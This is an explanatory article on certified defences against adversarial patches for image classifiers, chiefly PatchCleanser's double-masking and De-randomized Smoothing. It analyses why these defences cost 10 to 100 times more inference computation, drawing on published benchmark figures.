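# Why certified defences against adversarial patches need 10 to 100 times more inference computation

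## Adversarial patches, certificates and the measured overhead

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker controls completely and uses to make an image classifier give the wrong label. Brown and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017. An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a real object because the attack changes only a few pixels, by any amount, whereas many other attacks change every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. The usual example is a sticker that makes a car's camera system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

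Defences against patches are either heuristic or certified. A heuristic defence looks for features typical of patches, such as abrupt changes of colour, and tries to remove them. A certified defence provides a proof, for a particular image, that no patch within stated limits can change the answer. The most accurate certified defences now label ordinary images almost as well as an undefended classifier on ImageNet, the field's main test, which consists of photographs in 1,000 classes. However, they run the network many times for each image, and the usual figure for the extra computation is 10 to 100 times.

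### The attacker's rules

Most work on certified defences uses one set of rules, known as the threat model. The attacker may overwrite one square region of the image. The defender knows the largest size the square can have, but not where it will be. Inside the square the attacker may set the pixels to anything, and the attacker also knows the defence in full, including the network's weights. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, write the set of images that an attacker can make from an image $x$ as

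$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \{\, r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot x' \,\}$$

Here $r$ is a grid with zeros inside the patch and ones elsewhere, $x'$ is any image, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The resulting image matches the original outside the patch and $x'$ inside it. The grid $r$ ranges over every allowed patch position.

The usual test puts a 32 by 32 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 image, covering about 2% of its area. The patch fits in 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 places across and 193 down, or 37,249 positions. Each of its 1,024 pixels has three eight-bit colour values, so there are $2^{24576}$ possible contents, a number of about 7,400 digits. With this many possibilities, testing patches one by one cannot prove that a defence works against all of them. Xiang and colleagues give both counts in the slides for their conference talk.

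A certificate for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is a proof that

$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{A}(x): \; M(x') = y$$

where $M$ is the whole defended system. "For all" has to mean all. The attacker chooses the position and the content after studying the defence, so a proof that covered 37,248 positions would simply send the attacker to the remaining one.

A patch has too many possible contents to check one by one, so a proof has to cover them all at once. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified patch defence, which does this with intervals. It fixes one position and lets every pixel in the patch range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). It then works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit of the network could take. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible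 score of every other label, no content at that position can change the answer. One calculation therefore covers all contents, but the defender must repeat it for every position. An image $m$ pixels wide and a patch $n$ pixels wide give $(m-n+1)^2$ positions.

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. If a defence has a certified robust accuracy of 61.6%, no attacker who keeps to the rules can push its accuracy on that test set below 61.6%. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended system labels correctly.

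The guarantee also covers patches of other shapes that fit inside the assumed square, because an attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. It does not cover a patch larger than the defender assumed, and a second patch needs a separate proof. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise certified defences for requiring the size and number of patches to be fixed in advance, since real attackers don't have to keep to either.

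### Why filters have not replaced proofs

If a fast filter could find and remove patches reliably, few people would spend the extra computation on a proof. Chiang and colleagues tested two such filters before building their own defence. Local Gradient Smoothing dims the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to do inside a patch. Digital Watermarking blanks out dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier is unusually sensitive.

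Against a standard attack that ignored the filters and used a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, the classifier with the smoothing filter kept an accuracy of 78% and the one with the blanking filter 56%. Chiang and colleagues then let the attacker take the filter into account. For the smoothing filter, they included the smoothing step when computing how to adjust the patch. The blanking step has no useful gradient, so they did the computation as if that step left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 14% with smoothing and 13% with blanking, and to 3% and 5% with a patch of 60 by 60 pixels. The filters failed even though the attacker was restricted to the corners of the image, which made the defence easier.

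An attack that fails gives only an upper limit on how robust a system is, and the next attack may lower it. Newer attacks have continued to do so. *IAP* (2025) tests a patch that is hard for people to see against six filters on an ImageNet classifier, Digital Watermarking again and five newer ones. The patch succeeded between 79% and 100% of the time, depending on the filter. Against one of them, SAC, four older attacks had succeeded at most 11.6% of the time, but the new patch succeeded every time. The attackers made the patch using the classifier alone, without tuning it against the filters. However, the patch was large, covering 14% of the image, and the attack weakens as the patch shrinks.

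Some filters have proved more robust. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences for object detectors, networks that both locate and name the objects in an image. Attackers who knew the defence easily defeated SAC but had little success against another filter, PAD. Against a known attack with a single patch, PAD and a filter called NutNet reached about 87% average precision, a standard detection score, while the certified defence ObjectSeeker reached 69%. A good filter can therefore do better than a certified defence against existing attacks. But Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resilience to its large segmentation model, through which attackers find it hard to optimise a patch, and a better optimiser could overcome that difficulty. PAD also took around 30 seconds per image in their tests.

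*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent filter that needs less computation and is designed for small devices. It slides a 50-pixel window over the image, measures how strongly the pixels in each window depend on those around them, and flattens the contents of windows that look statistically odd. On a laptop, a standard patch attack cut a vision transformer's accuracy from 83.9% to zero, and the filter restored it to 77.9%. The tests used published attacks. The team accepts that an attacker who adapts to the filter may do better, but reports no test of such an attack.

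Even this filter takes between 2.1 and 5.5 times as long as the classifier it protects, depending on the device and the network, according to the running times that Chattopadhyay and colleagues list. The filter runs on the main processor and the classifier on the graphics processor, so the two can partly overlap. *RECLAIM* (2026), which concerns heuristic defences for camera-guided robots, reports 2.1 times the undefended decision time for its own method and 9.1 times for an accelerated version of PAD. Giving up the guarantee therefore saves less computation than one might expect, since a filter at 9 times needs about as much as the less demanding of the slow certified defences.

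### Inference and certification are separate costs

A certified defence involves two computations, inference and certification, and it is easy to attribute the overhead of one to the other. Inference runs whenever the system is in use, taking an image with an unknown label and returning a label. Certification checks whether the proof's condition holds for an image. Researchers usually run it once, over a test set of clean images with known labels, to find the certified robust accuracy. Xiang and colleagues stress that their check needs the correct label, so it cannot run on live images. The test-set result serves as an estimate of how the system will perform in use.

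Certification itself can be slow. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, needed 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They cite 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser, the leading defence that works by masking parts of the image. Both take between two and three seconds per image. But a developer runs certification only once for each system and test set, and the 10 to 100 times figure covers only inference.

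The interval method of Chiang and colleagues takes much more computation to certify an image than to label one. To certify a single image, they checked every patch position, which they called tolerable at evaluation time. To label an image, the trained network needs only one forward pass (one run of the network on one input), the same as an undefended model. Its weaknesses are accuracy and scale. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, their best network for patches of 5 by 5 pixels had a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified robust accuracy of 30.3%, and they did not expect the method to scale to ImageNet.

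If users want a certificate with each answer, certification can no longer be kept separate from deployment, and the system has to repeat the certification computation for every image. Zhou and colleagues aim to provide such certificates, including for images that already carry a patch.

### Three ways to measure the cost

Throughput is the number of images a system handles per second. The overhead factor is the undefended model's throughput divided by the defended model's throughput on the same hardware. Latency is the time from receiving one image to returning its label. FLOPs (floating-point operations) are a count of the arithmetic needed to process one image, regardless of the hardware.

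Throughput suits a data centre, where images arrive in bulk, but it depends on batch size and is a poor measure of how long any one image waits. With four images per batch, Xiang and colleagues measured about 191 images per second for an undefended vision transformer and 2.1 for PatchCleanser, a factor of 91. With one image at a time, the rates were 113 and 2.0, a factor of 57. The factor probably drops because a single image leaves a graphics processor partly idle, while PatchCleanser fills the processor with many masked copies of each image. The factor of 57 is more relevant for a camera that must process each frame as it arrives.

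Latency matters most for a car or a robot, and the worst case can be much slower than the average. The robot defence in *RECLAIM* takes 549 milliseconds per decision on average. Most decisions take 263 milliseconds, about the same as with no defence, but an occasional full check takes 5,854. The throughput figures of Xiang and colleagues have a similar limitation, because they measured them on clean images. PatchCleanser does additional work when its first round of predictions disagrees, and a patch can cause that disagreement.

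FLOPs don't depend on the hardware, which makes them a convenient measure. But they don't show whether operations can run in parallel or must run in sequence, and this can affect speed more than the number of operations does. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, needs 4.1 billion operations per image, while the vision transformer ViT-B needs 17.6 billion. But in the same tests, ResNet-50 took 11.8 milliseconds to process a single image and ViT-B took 7.5.

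### Where "10 to 100 times" comes from

The 10-to-100-times figure comes from the PatchCURE paper, which Xiang and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. They apply it to state-of-the-art defences in general in the abstract, but only to "many defenses" in the introduction, where they cite PatchCleanser, Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP. In their slides, they attribute it to repeated runs of the entire network on masked images. *CertMask* (2025), another masking defence, still aims to reduce PatchCleanser's "substantial computational overhead".

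The paper also reports measurements that can test the 10-to-100-times figure. Xiang and colleagues ran all the defences on one NVIDIA RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card, and re-implemented those without public code. They used the usual threat model, in which one patch of 32 by 32 pixels can appear anywhere on an ImageNet image. PatchCleanser compares predictions on masked copies of the image. De-randomized Smoothing, Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP take a vote over many partial views. PatchGuard makes one pass through a network whose internal features each depend on a small part of the image. PatchCURE, the team's own design, repeats only part of the network's computation.

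The table shows each defence's overhead as a ratio. For throughput, this is the undefended model's figure divided by the defence's. For latency and FLOPs, it is the defence's figure divided by the undefended model's. Throughput is measured at a batch size of four and latency at a batch size of one. The undefended models are ViT-B, which processes 191.7 images per second, and ResNet-50, which processes 295.5. Where a defence has several settings, "robust" means the one with the highest certified robust accuracy and "fast" means the one with the highest throughput.

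| Defence | Compared with | Images per second | Overhead factor (throughput) | Latency ratio | FLOPs ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, robust | ViT-B | 2.1 | 91 | 61 | 68 |
| PatchCleanser, fast | ViT-B | 12.5 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Smoothed ViT, robust | ViT-B | 0.8 | 240 | 210 | 52 |
| Smoothed ViT, fast | ViT-B | 20.5 | 9 | 24 | 3.6 |
| ViP, robust | ViT-B | 0.8 | 240 | 218 | 224 |
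| ViP, fast | ViT-B | 7.7 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| ECViT | ViT-B | 2.25 | 85 | 213 | 52 |
| De-randomized Smoothing | ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 197 | 210 | 225 |
| PatchGuard | ResNet-50 | 177.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| PatchCURE, fast | ViT-B | 189.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Measured by throughput, only four of the ten rows show a slowdown of 10 to 100 times. Three show a slowdown near 200 times or above, and Xiang and colleagues mention one of more than 200 times for De-randomized Smoothing. The range of 10 to 100 fairly describes PatchCleanser, which people most want to use because it has the best accuracy of the older defences. It does not describe certified defences in general, because some fall below the range and others above it.

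Some of these figures are uncertain. The overhead of the fast version of Smoothed ViT is 3.6, 9 or 24 times the undefended model, depending on the measure. ECViT has almost the same latency and FLOPs as the robust Smoothed ViT but nearly three times higher throughput, so one of those figures is probably wrong, and the 85 is uncertain. PatchGuard is listed elsewhere in the same paper at 162.9 images per second, which would make its factor 1.8. These discrepancies are far too small to account for the difference between a factor of 2 and a factor of 200.

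The measured overhead also depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. PatchGuard is 1.7 times slower than a plain ResNet-50, but it builds on a modified ResNet-50 that runs at about 190 images per second with no defence. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from changing the network, and the step that secures the prediction adds less than a tenth to the inference time.

PatchGuard's proof covers the same patch as PatchCleanser's, at any position and with any content, but PatchGuard labels 54.6% of clean images correctly and PatchCleanser 82.5%. Is the extra computation needed for the guarantee itself, or for keeping accuracy high while giving it?

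## Masking the image: accuracy bought with dozens of passes

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) designed PatchCleanser to give a guarantee without losing accuracy. In *PatchCleanser*, they attribute the low accuracy of earlier certified defences to the networks those defences required. Most needed a network with small receptive fields, meaning that only a small part of the image can influence each feature. This limits the number of features a patch can corrupt, but it also means that no feature carries information about a whole object. PatchGuard, among the most accurate of these defences, had a clean accuracy of about 55%, while undefended networks reached 80% to 90%. *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the same work, describes this gap as a reason not to deploy such defences.

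PatchCleanser masks the patch before the image reaches the network. If a blank square covers every pixel that the attacker controls, the rest of the photograph is unaltered, and a good classifier can usually still label it. The defence uses only the label that the network outputs, so it works with any classifier, and a developer can swap in a better one later.

Xiang and colleagues tested their defence on three networks on ImageNet, against a patch covering 2% of the image. Clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.9% with a vision transformer (ViT), from 82.3% to 81.6% with a ResNet, and from 80.2% to 79.4% with ResMLP, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The certified robust accuracies were 62.1%, 53.0% and 53.8% respectively. The best earlier defence, PatchGuard, had reached 26.0%.

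The defender does not know where the patch is, so the system has to try masks in many places and run the network on each masked copy.

### How many masks it takes

The masks have to form a covering mask set, which means that wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one mask hides all of it. Write each mask $m$ as a grid with zeros where it hides the image and ones elsewhere, and each patch position $r$ in the same way. The set $\mathcal{M}$ is covering if

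$$\forall r \in \mathcal{R},\ \exists m \in \mathcal{M}:\ m[i,j] \le r[i,j] \ \text{ for all } (i,j)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains every allowed patch position.

The simplest covering set has one patch-sized mask for each position the patch could occupy. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, that makes 193² = 37,249 masks. An undefended ViT took 16.7 milliseconds per image on the team's hardware, so running it on every masked copy would take more than ten minutes. Larger masks reduce the number needed because each one can hide the patch in many positions.

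Take a single row of $n$ pixels, a patch $p$ pixels wide and a mask $m$ pixels wide. A mask that starts at pixel $i$ hides the whole patch if the patch starts anywhere from $i$ to $i + m - p$. It therefore handles $m - p + 1$ neighbouring starting points. If the next mask starts exactly that many pixels further along, no starting point falls between the two. Calling this step the stride $s$ gives $s = m - p + 1$, or $m = p + s - 1$. The patch has $n - p + 1$ possible starting points in the row, and $k$ masks handle $ks$ of them, so $ks$ must be at least $n - p + 1$. The smallest stride that satisfies this is

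$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

Applying the same rule to rows and columns gives $k^2$ square masks. PatchCleanser's default is $k = 6$. The stride is then 193/6 rounded up, or 33 pixels, and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. Along each axis, they start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one shifted back to end at the image's edge. With $k = 2$, the stride is 97 pixels and the masks are 128 pixels wide.

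The table applies the formula to the usual test. The last column gives the largest share of the image that two masks in the set can hide together, which matters for the proof.

| Number of masks | Stride (pixels) | Mask width (pixels) | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two masks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 193 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 97 | 128 | 33% | 63% |
| 9 | 65 | 96 | 18% | 37% |
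| 16 | 49 | 80 | 13% | 26% |
| 25 | 39 | 70 | 10% | 20% |
| 36 | 33 | 64 | 8% | 16% |
| 37,249 | 1 | 32 | 2% | 4% |

The top row is useless in practice, but it shows why PatchCleanser needs extra passes. A single mask as large as the image covers every patch position, so the attacker can't change the prediction, but the network receives none of the image. With more masks, each one can be smaller, which leaves more of the image for the network to use. The extra computation therefore goes towards accuracy, since the guarantee alone takes only one pass.

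### Double-masking, step by step

With 36 masks, one of the masked copies is free of the patch, but the system can't tell which. A majority vote would usually pick the wrong label. The masks barely overlap in the patch positions they handle, so for about 95% of positions only one mask hides the whole patch, and a successful attack could win the vote by 35 to 1. Always taking the minority label would be no better, since the attacker could then create a false minority.

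PatchCleanser resolves this with an algorithm called double-masking. In the first round, it applies each of the 36 masks to the image in turn and records the network's label, known as the one-mask prediction. If all 36 labels match, it returns that label and stops. This usually happens on a clean image, since hiding 8% of a photograph rarely changes what it appears to show.

If the predictions differ, the system takes in turn each mask that gave a label other than the most common one. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks as a second one, and runs the network on the results. If all 36 two-mask predictions agree, the system returns their label. Otherwise, it moves on to the next disagreeing mask. If none of these masks leads to agreement, it returns the most common label from the first round.

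Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a photograph of a dog to make the network answer "cat". In the first round, 34 of the 36 masks leave the patch working and give "cat". One mask hides the whole patch and gives "dog", and another covers half the patch and gives "fox". The system checks the "fox" mask by adding second masks. One of these hides the whole patch and changes the label to "dog". Since the two-mask predictions disagree, the system discards "fox". It then checks the "dog" mask, which already hides the patch. A second mask only removes a little more of the photograph, so all 36 predictions are "dog". The system returns "dog" after 108 passes.

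Double-masking can also misclassify an image that hasn't been attacked. If one mask hides a dog's head and the network predicts "fox" whatever else the system hides, the system returns "fox". But this requires 36 wrong predictions with the same label, which helps to explain why PatchCleanser loses less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

### Why two correct masks are enough

The proof rests on a condition called two-mask correctness. A network $F$ satisfies it for a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$ if

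$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

The condition is that the network labels the clean image $x$ correctly under every pair of masks. The two masks may be the same, so the condition also includes each mask on its own. By the theorem, if the mask set is covering and the condition holds for $x$, double-masking returns the correct label $y$ for every image $x'$ that an attacker can make from $x$.

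To see why, let $m^*$ be a mask that hides the whole patch. The attacked image and the clean image differ only inside the patch, so they become identical once $m^*$ is in place: $x' \odot m^* = x \odot m^*$. By two-mask correctness, the network therefore answers $y$ whenever $m^*$ is one of the masks, alone or with any other. The algorithm can stop in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong label:

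- It can stop after the first round because all predictions agree. One of those predictions comes from $m^*$ and is $y$, so the agreed label is $y$.
- It can return the label of a disagreeing mask, which requires all the two-mask predictions for that mask to agree. One of the second masks is $m^*$, and with it the network answers $y$. The agreed label must again be $y$.
- It can fall back on the most common label. If that label were wrong, $m^*$ would be among the disagreeing masks, because its label is $y$. All its two-mask predictions are $y$, so the algorithm would have returned $y$ before reaching this step.

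The argument doesn't depend on the network's structure or the patch's contents. Once $m^*$ is in place, the clean and attacked images are the same, so the network's answers on the clean image determine the result under attack. Certification therefore needs only clean images and no simulated attack. The defender doesn't know which mask will be $m^*$, so must check all pairs of masks.

An image that fails the check is probably vulnerable, but not certainly. Notes published with the code in Princeton INSPIRE Research Group's *PatchCleanser* (2021) describe an attack on such images. The attacker finds a pair of masks that gives a wrong label, places the patch under one of them, and adjusts the patch's contents until the most common label is wrong too. According to the notes, this "shouldn't be too hard".

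Xiang and colleagues tested a simpler attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, using patches optimised against the undefended network. With 100 optimisation steps and one random position, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 1.7% and PatchCleanser's to 77.2%. With 200 steps and ten positions, the figures were 0% and 69.9%. The certified robust accuracy on the same images was 63.6%, and an attack designed for PatchCleanser would presumably push its accuracy closer to that lower bound.

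### Counting the passes

If the 36 one-mask predictions agree, PatchCleanser needs 36 forward passes. Each disagreeing mask it examines adds another 36. In the worst case, all 36 masks give different labels. PatchCleanser then treats one label as the most common and the other 35 masks as disagreeing, for a total of 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 passes.

Certification requires a prediction for every pair of masks, but the order within a pair doesn't matter. This leaves 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 distinct cases, including 36 single masks, and the published code computes only these 666. For the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, that is 33 million passes, which explains why certifying PatchCleanser takes well over a day on one graphics card. A system that stored its predictions during inference could likewise limit itself to 666 passes per image.

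An attacker can increase the computation needed for inference without changing the answer. A patch that pushes the network towards one wrong label typically leaves a single disagreeing mask, which doubles the number of passes to 72. An attacker who wanted to waste time would design a patch to produce different labels under different masks. Ten disagreeing masks would bring the total to as many as 396 passes. The full 1,296 would take about 24 seconds at the speed measured in the next experiment.

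Xiang and colleagues did not measure how close a real patch could come to that maximum. They offer an alternative second round, called challenger masking. Its worst-case computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but its clean accuracy is slightly lower.

### What more masks buy

Xiang and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy on 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They used a ViT and a patch covering 2% of the image, and processed one image at a time on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. With four masks, the defence took 78.8 milliseconds per image and had a clean accuracy of 82.7% and a certified robust accuracy of 44.3%. With 36 masks, it took 672.4 milliseconds, and the accuracies rose to 83.8% and 62.2%.

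Dividing the time by the number of masks gives 19.7 milliseconds in one case and 18.7 in the other, slightly more than the 16.7 that the undefended network needs for an image. The running time is therefore nearly proportional to the number of masks. The same is true of the other two networks. With four masks, the ResNet ran 4.7 times slower than without a defence and ResMLP 4.2 times slower. With 36 masks, the factors were 44 and 38, against 40 for the ViT. The choice of network has little effect on the slowdown, which depends mostly on how many times the system runs the network.

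Four masks are enough for most of the clean accuracy. Going from four to 36 adds 1.1 percentage points of clean accuracy and 17.9 points of certified robust accuracy, and takes 8.5 times as long to run. Clean accuracy depends on the network's predictions under one mask at a time, and double-masking tolerates some mistakes. Certification requires every prediction to be correct with two masks applied at once. With four masks, a pair can hide 63% of the image, and one wrong prediction among the ten distinct cases prevents certification. With 36 masks, 666 predictions must be correct, but each pair hides at most 16% of the image.

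Xiang and colleagues found that certified robust accuracy rises steeply at first as masks are added and then levels off, while the running time keeps growing. This is probably because adding masks narrows each one by less and less. By the formula, going from four masks to nine narrows each mask by 32 pixels, but going from 25 to 36 narrows it by only six, and no number of masks can make it narrower than the patch.

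### Where the factor of 91 comes from

In the 2024 PatchCURE paper, PatchCleanser ran 91 times slower than an undefended ViT, more than twice the factor of 40 in the original measurements. Xiang and colleagues don't list the number of masks, but they state in an appendix that they used PatchCleanser's default settings, which use 36 masks.

The operation counts in the same paper account for much of the difference. PatchCleanser needed 68 times as many operations per image as the undefended ViT. The ViT does as much arithmetic on blank pixels as on any others, so that is 68 passes per image. The first round uses 36, and the other 32 probably come from second rounds, the only step in the algorithm that adds passes. If so, the system examined an average of 0.9 disagreeing masks per clean image. Many images would need no second round, but an image with five disagreeing masks could need as many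 as 216 passes.

The rest of the difference comes from the time per pass. At 2.1 images per second, each of PatchCleanser's 68 passes took about 7 milliseconds. The undefended network, handling four images at once, took 5.2 milliseconds per image. Each PatchCleanser pass therefore took a third longer, so all 68 took 91 times as long as the undefended network took per image.

The original measurements used one image at a time, and the PatchCURE factor under that condition was only 57. It is less clear why the original factor was as low as 40. One reason may be that the original ViT was trained on a larger image collection, ImageNet-21k, which PatchCURE left out to make the comparison with other defences fair. A better-trained network would change its answer less often under a mask and so need fewer second rounds. The graphics card and the way the software groups masked copies also affect the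 factor, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

The faster PatchCleanser setting in the PatchCURE paper, with an overhead factor of 15, needed about 12 passes per image. Every image goes through the whole first round, so this setting can have at most 12 masks, and the largest square grid that fits is three by three. Assuming it used nine masks, increasing the number to 36 raised certified robust accuracy from 55.1% to 61.1% and clean accuracy from 82.0% to 82.5%, but cut throughput by a factor of six. A developer who can accept six points less certified accuracy can therefore avoid most of the overhead while still using PatchCleanser.

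### Parallel processors, skipped frames and lighter networks

Xiang and colleagues gave several replies to the objection that PatchCleanser is too slow, including that several graphics cards can split the masked copies between them. This works well for reducing latency because the 36 passes of the first round don't depend on one another. The team's workstation had eight cards, although they used only one for the timings. Eight cards could finish the first round in the time of five successive passes, and 36 cards in the time of one. A second round has to wait for the results of the first, but its passes can also run in parallel.

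The total work stays the same, however. Thirty-six cards that together label one image at a time could instead run 36 undefended networks, so adding cards reduces neither the overhead factor nor the electricity needed per image. A single card also has little spare capacity for PatchCleanser to use, because the masked copies of one image already take up most of it. More hardware can help an operator who needs quick answers and can pay for it, but it helps less in a car or a drone, where space and power are limited.

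The team also argue that a time-sensitive system could defend only some video frames. A defended answer takes 672 milliseconds, or about 20 frames at 30 frames per second. If the system defended one frame in every 20 and ran the undefended network on the other 19, the average overhead would fall from a factor of 40 to about 3.

But the certificate applies to a single image, and those 19 frames would have no protection. The system would need a rule for when a defended frame is classified as a stop sign and the frames around it as a speed limit. Always preferring the defended answer would be reasonable for a sign that stays in view for several seconds. But a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about nine metres in 672 milliseconds, so the answer would be out of date for anything that appears suddenly. An attacker who controls a screen could also try to show the patch only between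 defended frames. Skipping frames is a partial defence, suited to slowly changing scenes. A proof for the whole video would need assumptions about how the scene can change.

Xiang and colleagues also expected faster hardware and lighter networks to ease the problem. Faster hardware cuts inference time, but it also speeds up the undefended network, so the ratio changes little. A lighter network reduces accuracy. In the PatchCURE tests, PatchCleanser with a ResNet-50 handled 10.6 images per second, five times as many as with the ViT, with a clean accuracy of 78.3% and a certified robust accuracy of 53.1%. The faster setting with the ViT did better on all three measures, at 12.5 images per second, 82.0% and 55.1%. In this comparison, using few masks with a strong network was a better way to save time than switching to a lighter network.

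### Training the network to tolerate masks

Using fewer masks requires larger ones, which cause more mistakes. If a network could label an image correctly with half of it missing, four masks would work almost as well as 36. A network's accuracy on masked images depends partly on its design. Without special training, the ViT reached a certified robust accuracy of 59.4% on ImageNet and the ResNet reached 41.6%, although their undefended accuracies differ by only 2.5 points. Xiang and colleagues attribute the ViT's advantage to its greater robustness to masking, which other researchers had already observed.

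Training can improve this tolerance. Cutout, a standard technique originally used to improve ordinary accuracy, blanks out random squares in the training images. Xiang and colleagues used two squares of 128 by 128 pixels per image, the same width as the masks in the four-mask setting. With 36 masks on ImageNet, Cutout raised the ResNet's certified robust accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0%, but the ViT's only from 59.4% to 62.1% and ResMLP's from 53.1% to 53.8%. The team attribute the small gains partly to the difficulty of training on ImageNet.

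The effect was much larger on simpler images. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's certified robust accuracy rose from 39.4% to 78.8%, and the ViT's from 77.5% to 89.1%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the ResNet's certified accuracy rose from 0.9% to 65.3%. Its clean accuracy there was about 97% before and after, so a network can be very accurate on whole images and still fail almost every time under the worst pair of masks.

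Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* that standard Cutout, which masks random squares during training, does not prepare a network for all two-masked images. An image fails certification if the network misclassifies even one of its 666 masked versions, and the random training squares may seldom resemble that one. Their method, Greedy Cutout, trains the network on worst-case masked images. Trying every pair of masks to find the worst would take 666 passes per training image, as many as certification, so a greedy search, which needs fewer passes, is the natural choice. Greedy Cutout does not change PatchCleanser's inference or certification procedures.

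This kind of training moves some of the computation from inference to development, where it is done once. A network that tolerates larger masks needs fewer of them, and so fewer passes, for the same certified robust accuracy. Its predictions on clean images should also disagree less often, which would bring the average of 68 passes closer to the minimum of 36. Neither saving has been measured, because Xiang and colleagues compared training with and without Cutout only at the default number of masks and did not count second rounds.

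Training can't help when the masks hide the object. Xiang and colleagues found that certified robust accuracy is generally higher for images with larger objects, and that a 32-pixel square can completely cover a small one. The results also vary widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image in the hamster and African hunting dog classes, but only 4% of those in the screen and Appenzeller (a Swiss dog breed) classes.

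## Voting over partial views of the image

De-randomized Smoothing has the network classify one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, with everything else blanked out, whereas PatchCleanser hides only a small part of the image. It then takes a vote over all the strips. A small patch can touch only some of the strips, so if one label wins by a wide enough margin, no such patch can change the result. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method.

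### The lead that makes a label safe

A strip $b$ pixels wide can start at any of the $w$ pixel columns of the image $x$, wrapping around to the left if it runs past the right edge. This gives $w$ copies of the image, called ablations, each with all but one strip hidden. The defender trains a network on ablations, runs it on all $w$ ablations of $x$, and records the number $n_c(x)$ of strips that get each label $c$. The system returns the label with the most votes.

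Suppose a patch $m$ pixels wide starts at column $i$. A strip meets the patch if the strip starts anywhere from column $i - b + 1$ to column $i + m - 1$. That range contains

$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

starting positions. The other strips contain none of the attacker's pixels, so the network's answers on them stay the same.

In the worst case, all $\Delta$ strips had voted for the winning label and now vote for the runner-up. The winner loses $\Delta$ votes and the runner-up gains $\Delta$, so the lead shrinks by $2\Delta$. The label $c$ is therefore safe if

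$$n_c(x) > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'}(x) + 2(m + b - 1)$$

In the usual test, the image is 224 pixels wide and the patch is 32. With strips of 19 pixels, a patch can overlap 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 strips, and the winning label has to lead by more than 100 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the winning label needs 163 of the 224. If no other label gets more than nine votes, 110 is enough.

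Levine and Feizi also let a strip vote for several labels or for none, by counting every label whose score passes a threshold. The proof still works because a patch can change the count of any one label by at most $\Delta$. The condition is stricter than necessary, since some of the strips that meet the patch usually vote for another label already. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Gu et al., 2025) lists several later defences that certify more images by ruling out combinations of changed votes that no patch could cause.

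Unlike PatchCleanser's check, this one doesn't need the correct label, so the system can run it on live images. If the lead on an incoming image is large enough, the system would have given the same answer without a patch, because the patched and unpatched images differ only in one patch-sized square. The answer may still be wrong, since the certificate shows only that a patch did not change it.

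The vote does not depend on the patch size either. A developer using PatchCleanser has to assume a patch size before choosing the masks, whereas with voting, the winning class's lead determines how large a patch the certificate covers. A unanimous vote over 224 strips of 19 pixels covers any patch up to 93 pixels wide. Levine and Feizi found on small images that the best strip width hardly depended on the patch size, which suggests that one trained network can handle many patch sizes.

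### 224 strips, 224 passes

The 224 strips need 224 forward passes, each taking as much arithmetic as a pass over the whole image, because a convolutional network processes blank pixels like any others. This matches the overhead in the PatchCURE benchmark, which was 225 times by operation count and 197 times by throughput. The throughput figure may be lower because the processor runs more efficiently on many strips than on the undefended network's batches of four images.

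Every image takes the same number of passes, so an attacker can't slow the system down as they can with PatchCleanser, but clean images aren't any faster either. A system could stop early once the remaining votes couldn't change the winning label, but that takes at least 113 strips, so it would save at most half the passes. Certification adds almost no computation because it uses the winning label's lead, which the vote already gives. Levine and Feizi report a single time for classification and certification together, about 2.5 seconds of graphics-card time per ImageNet image.

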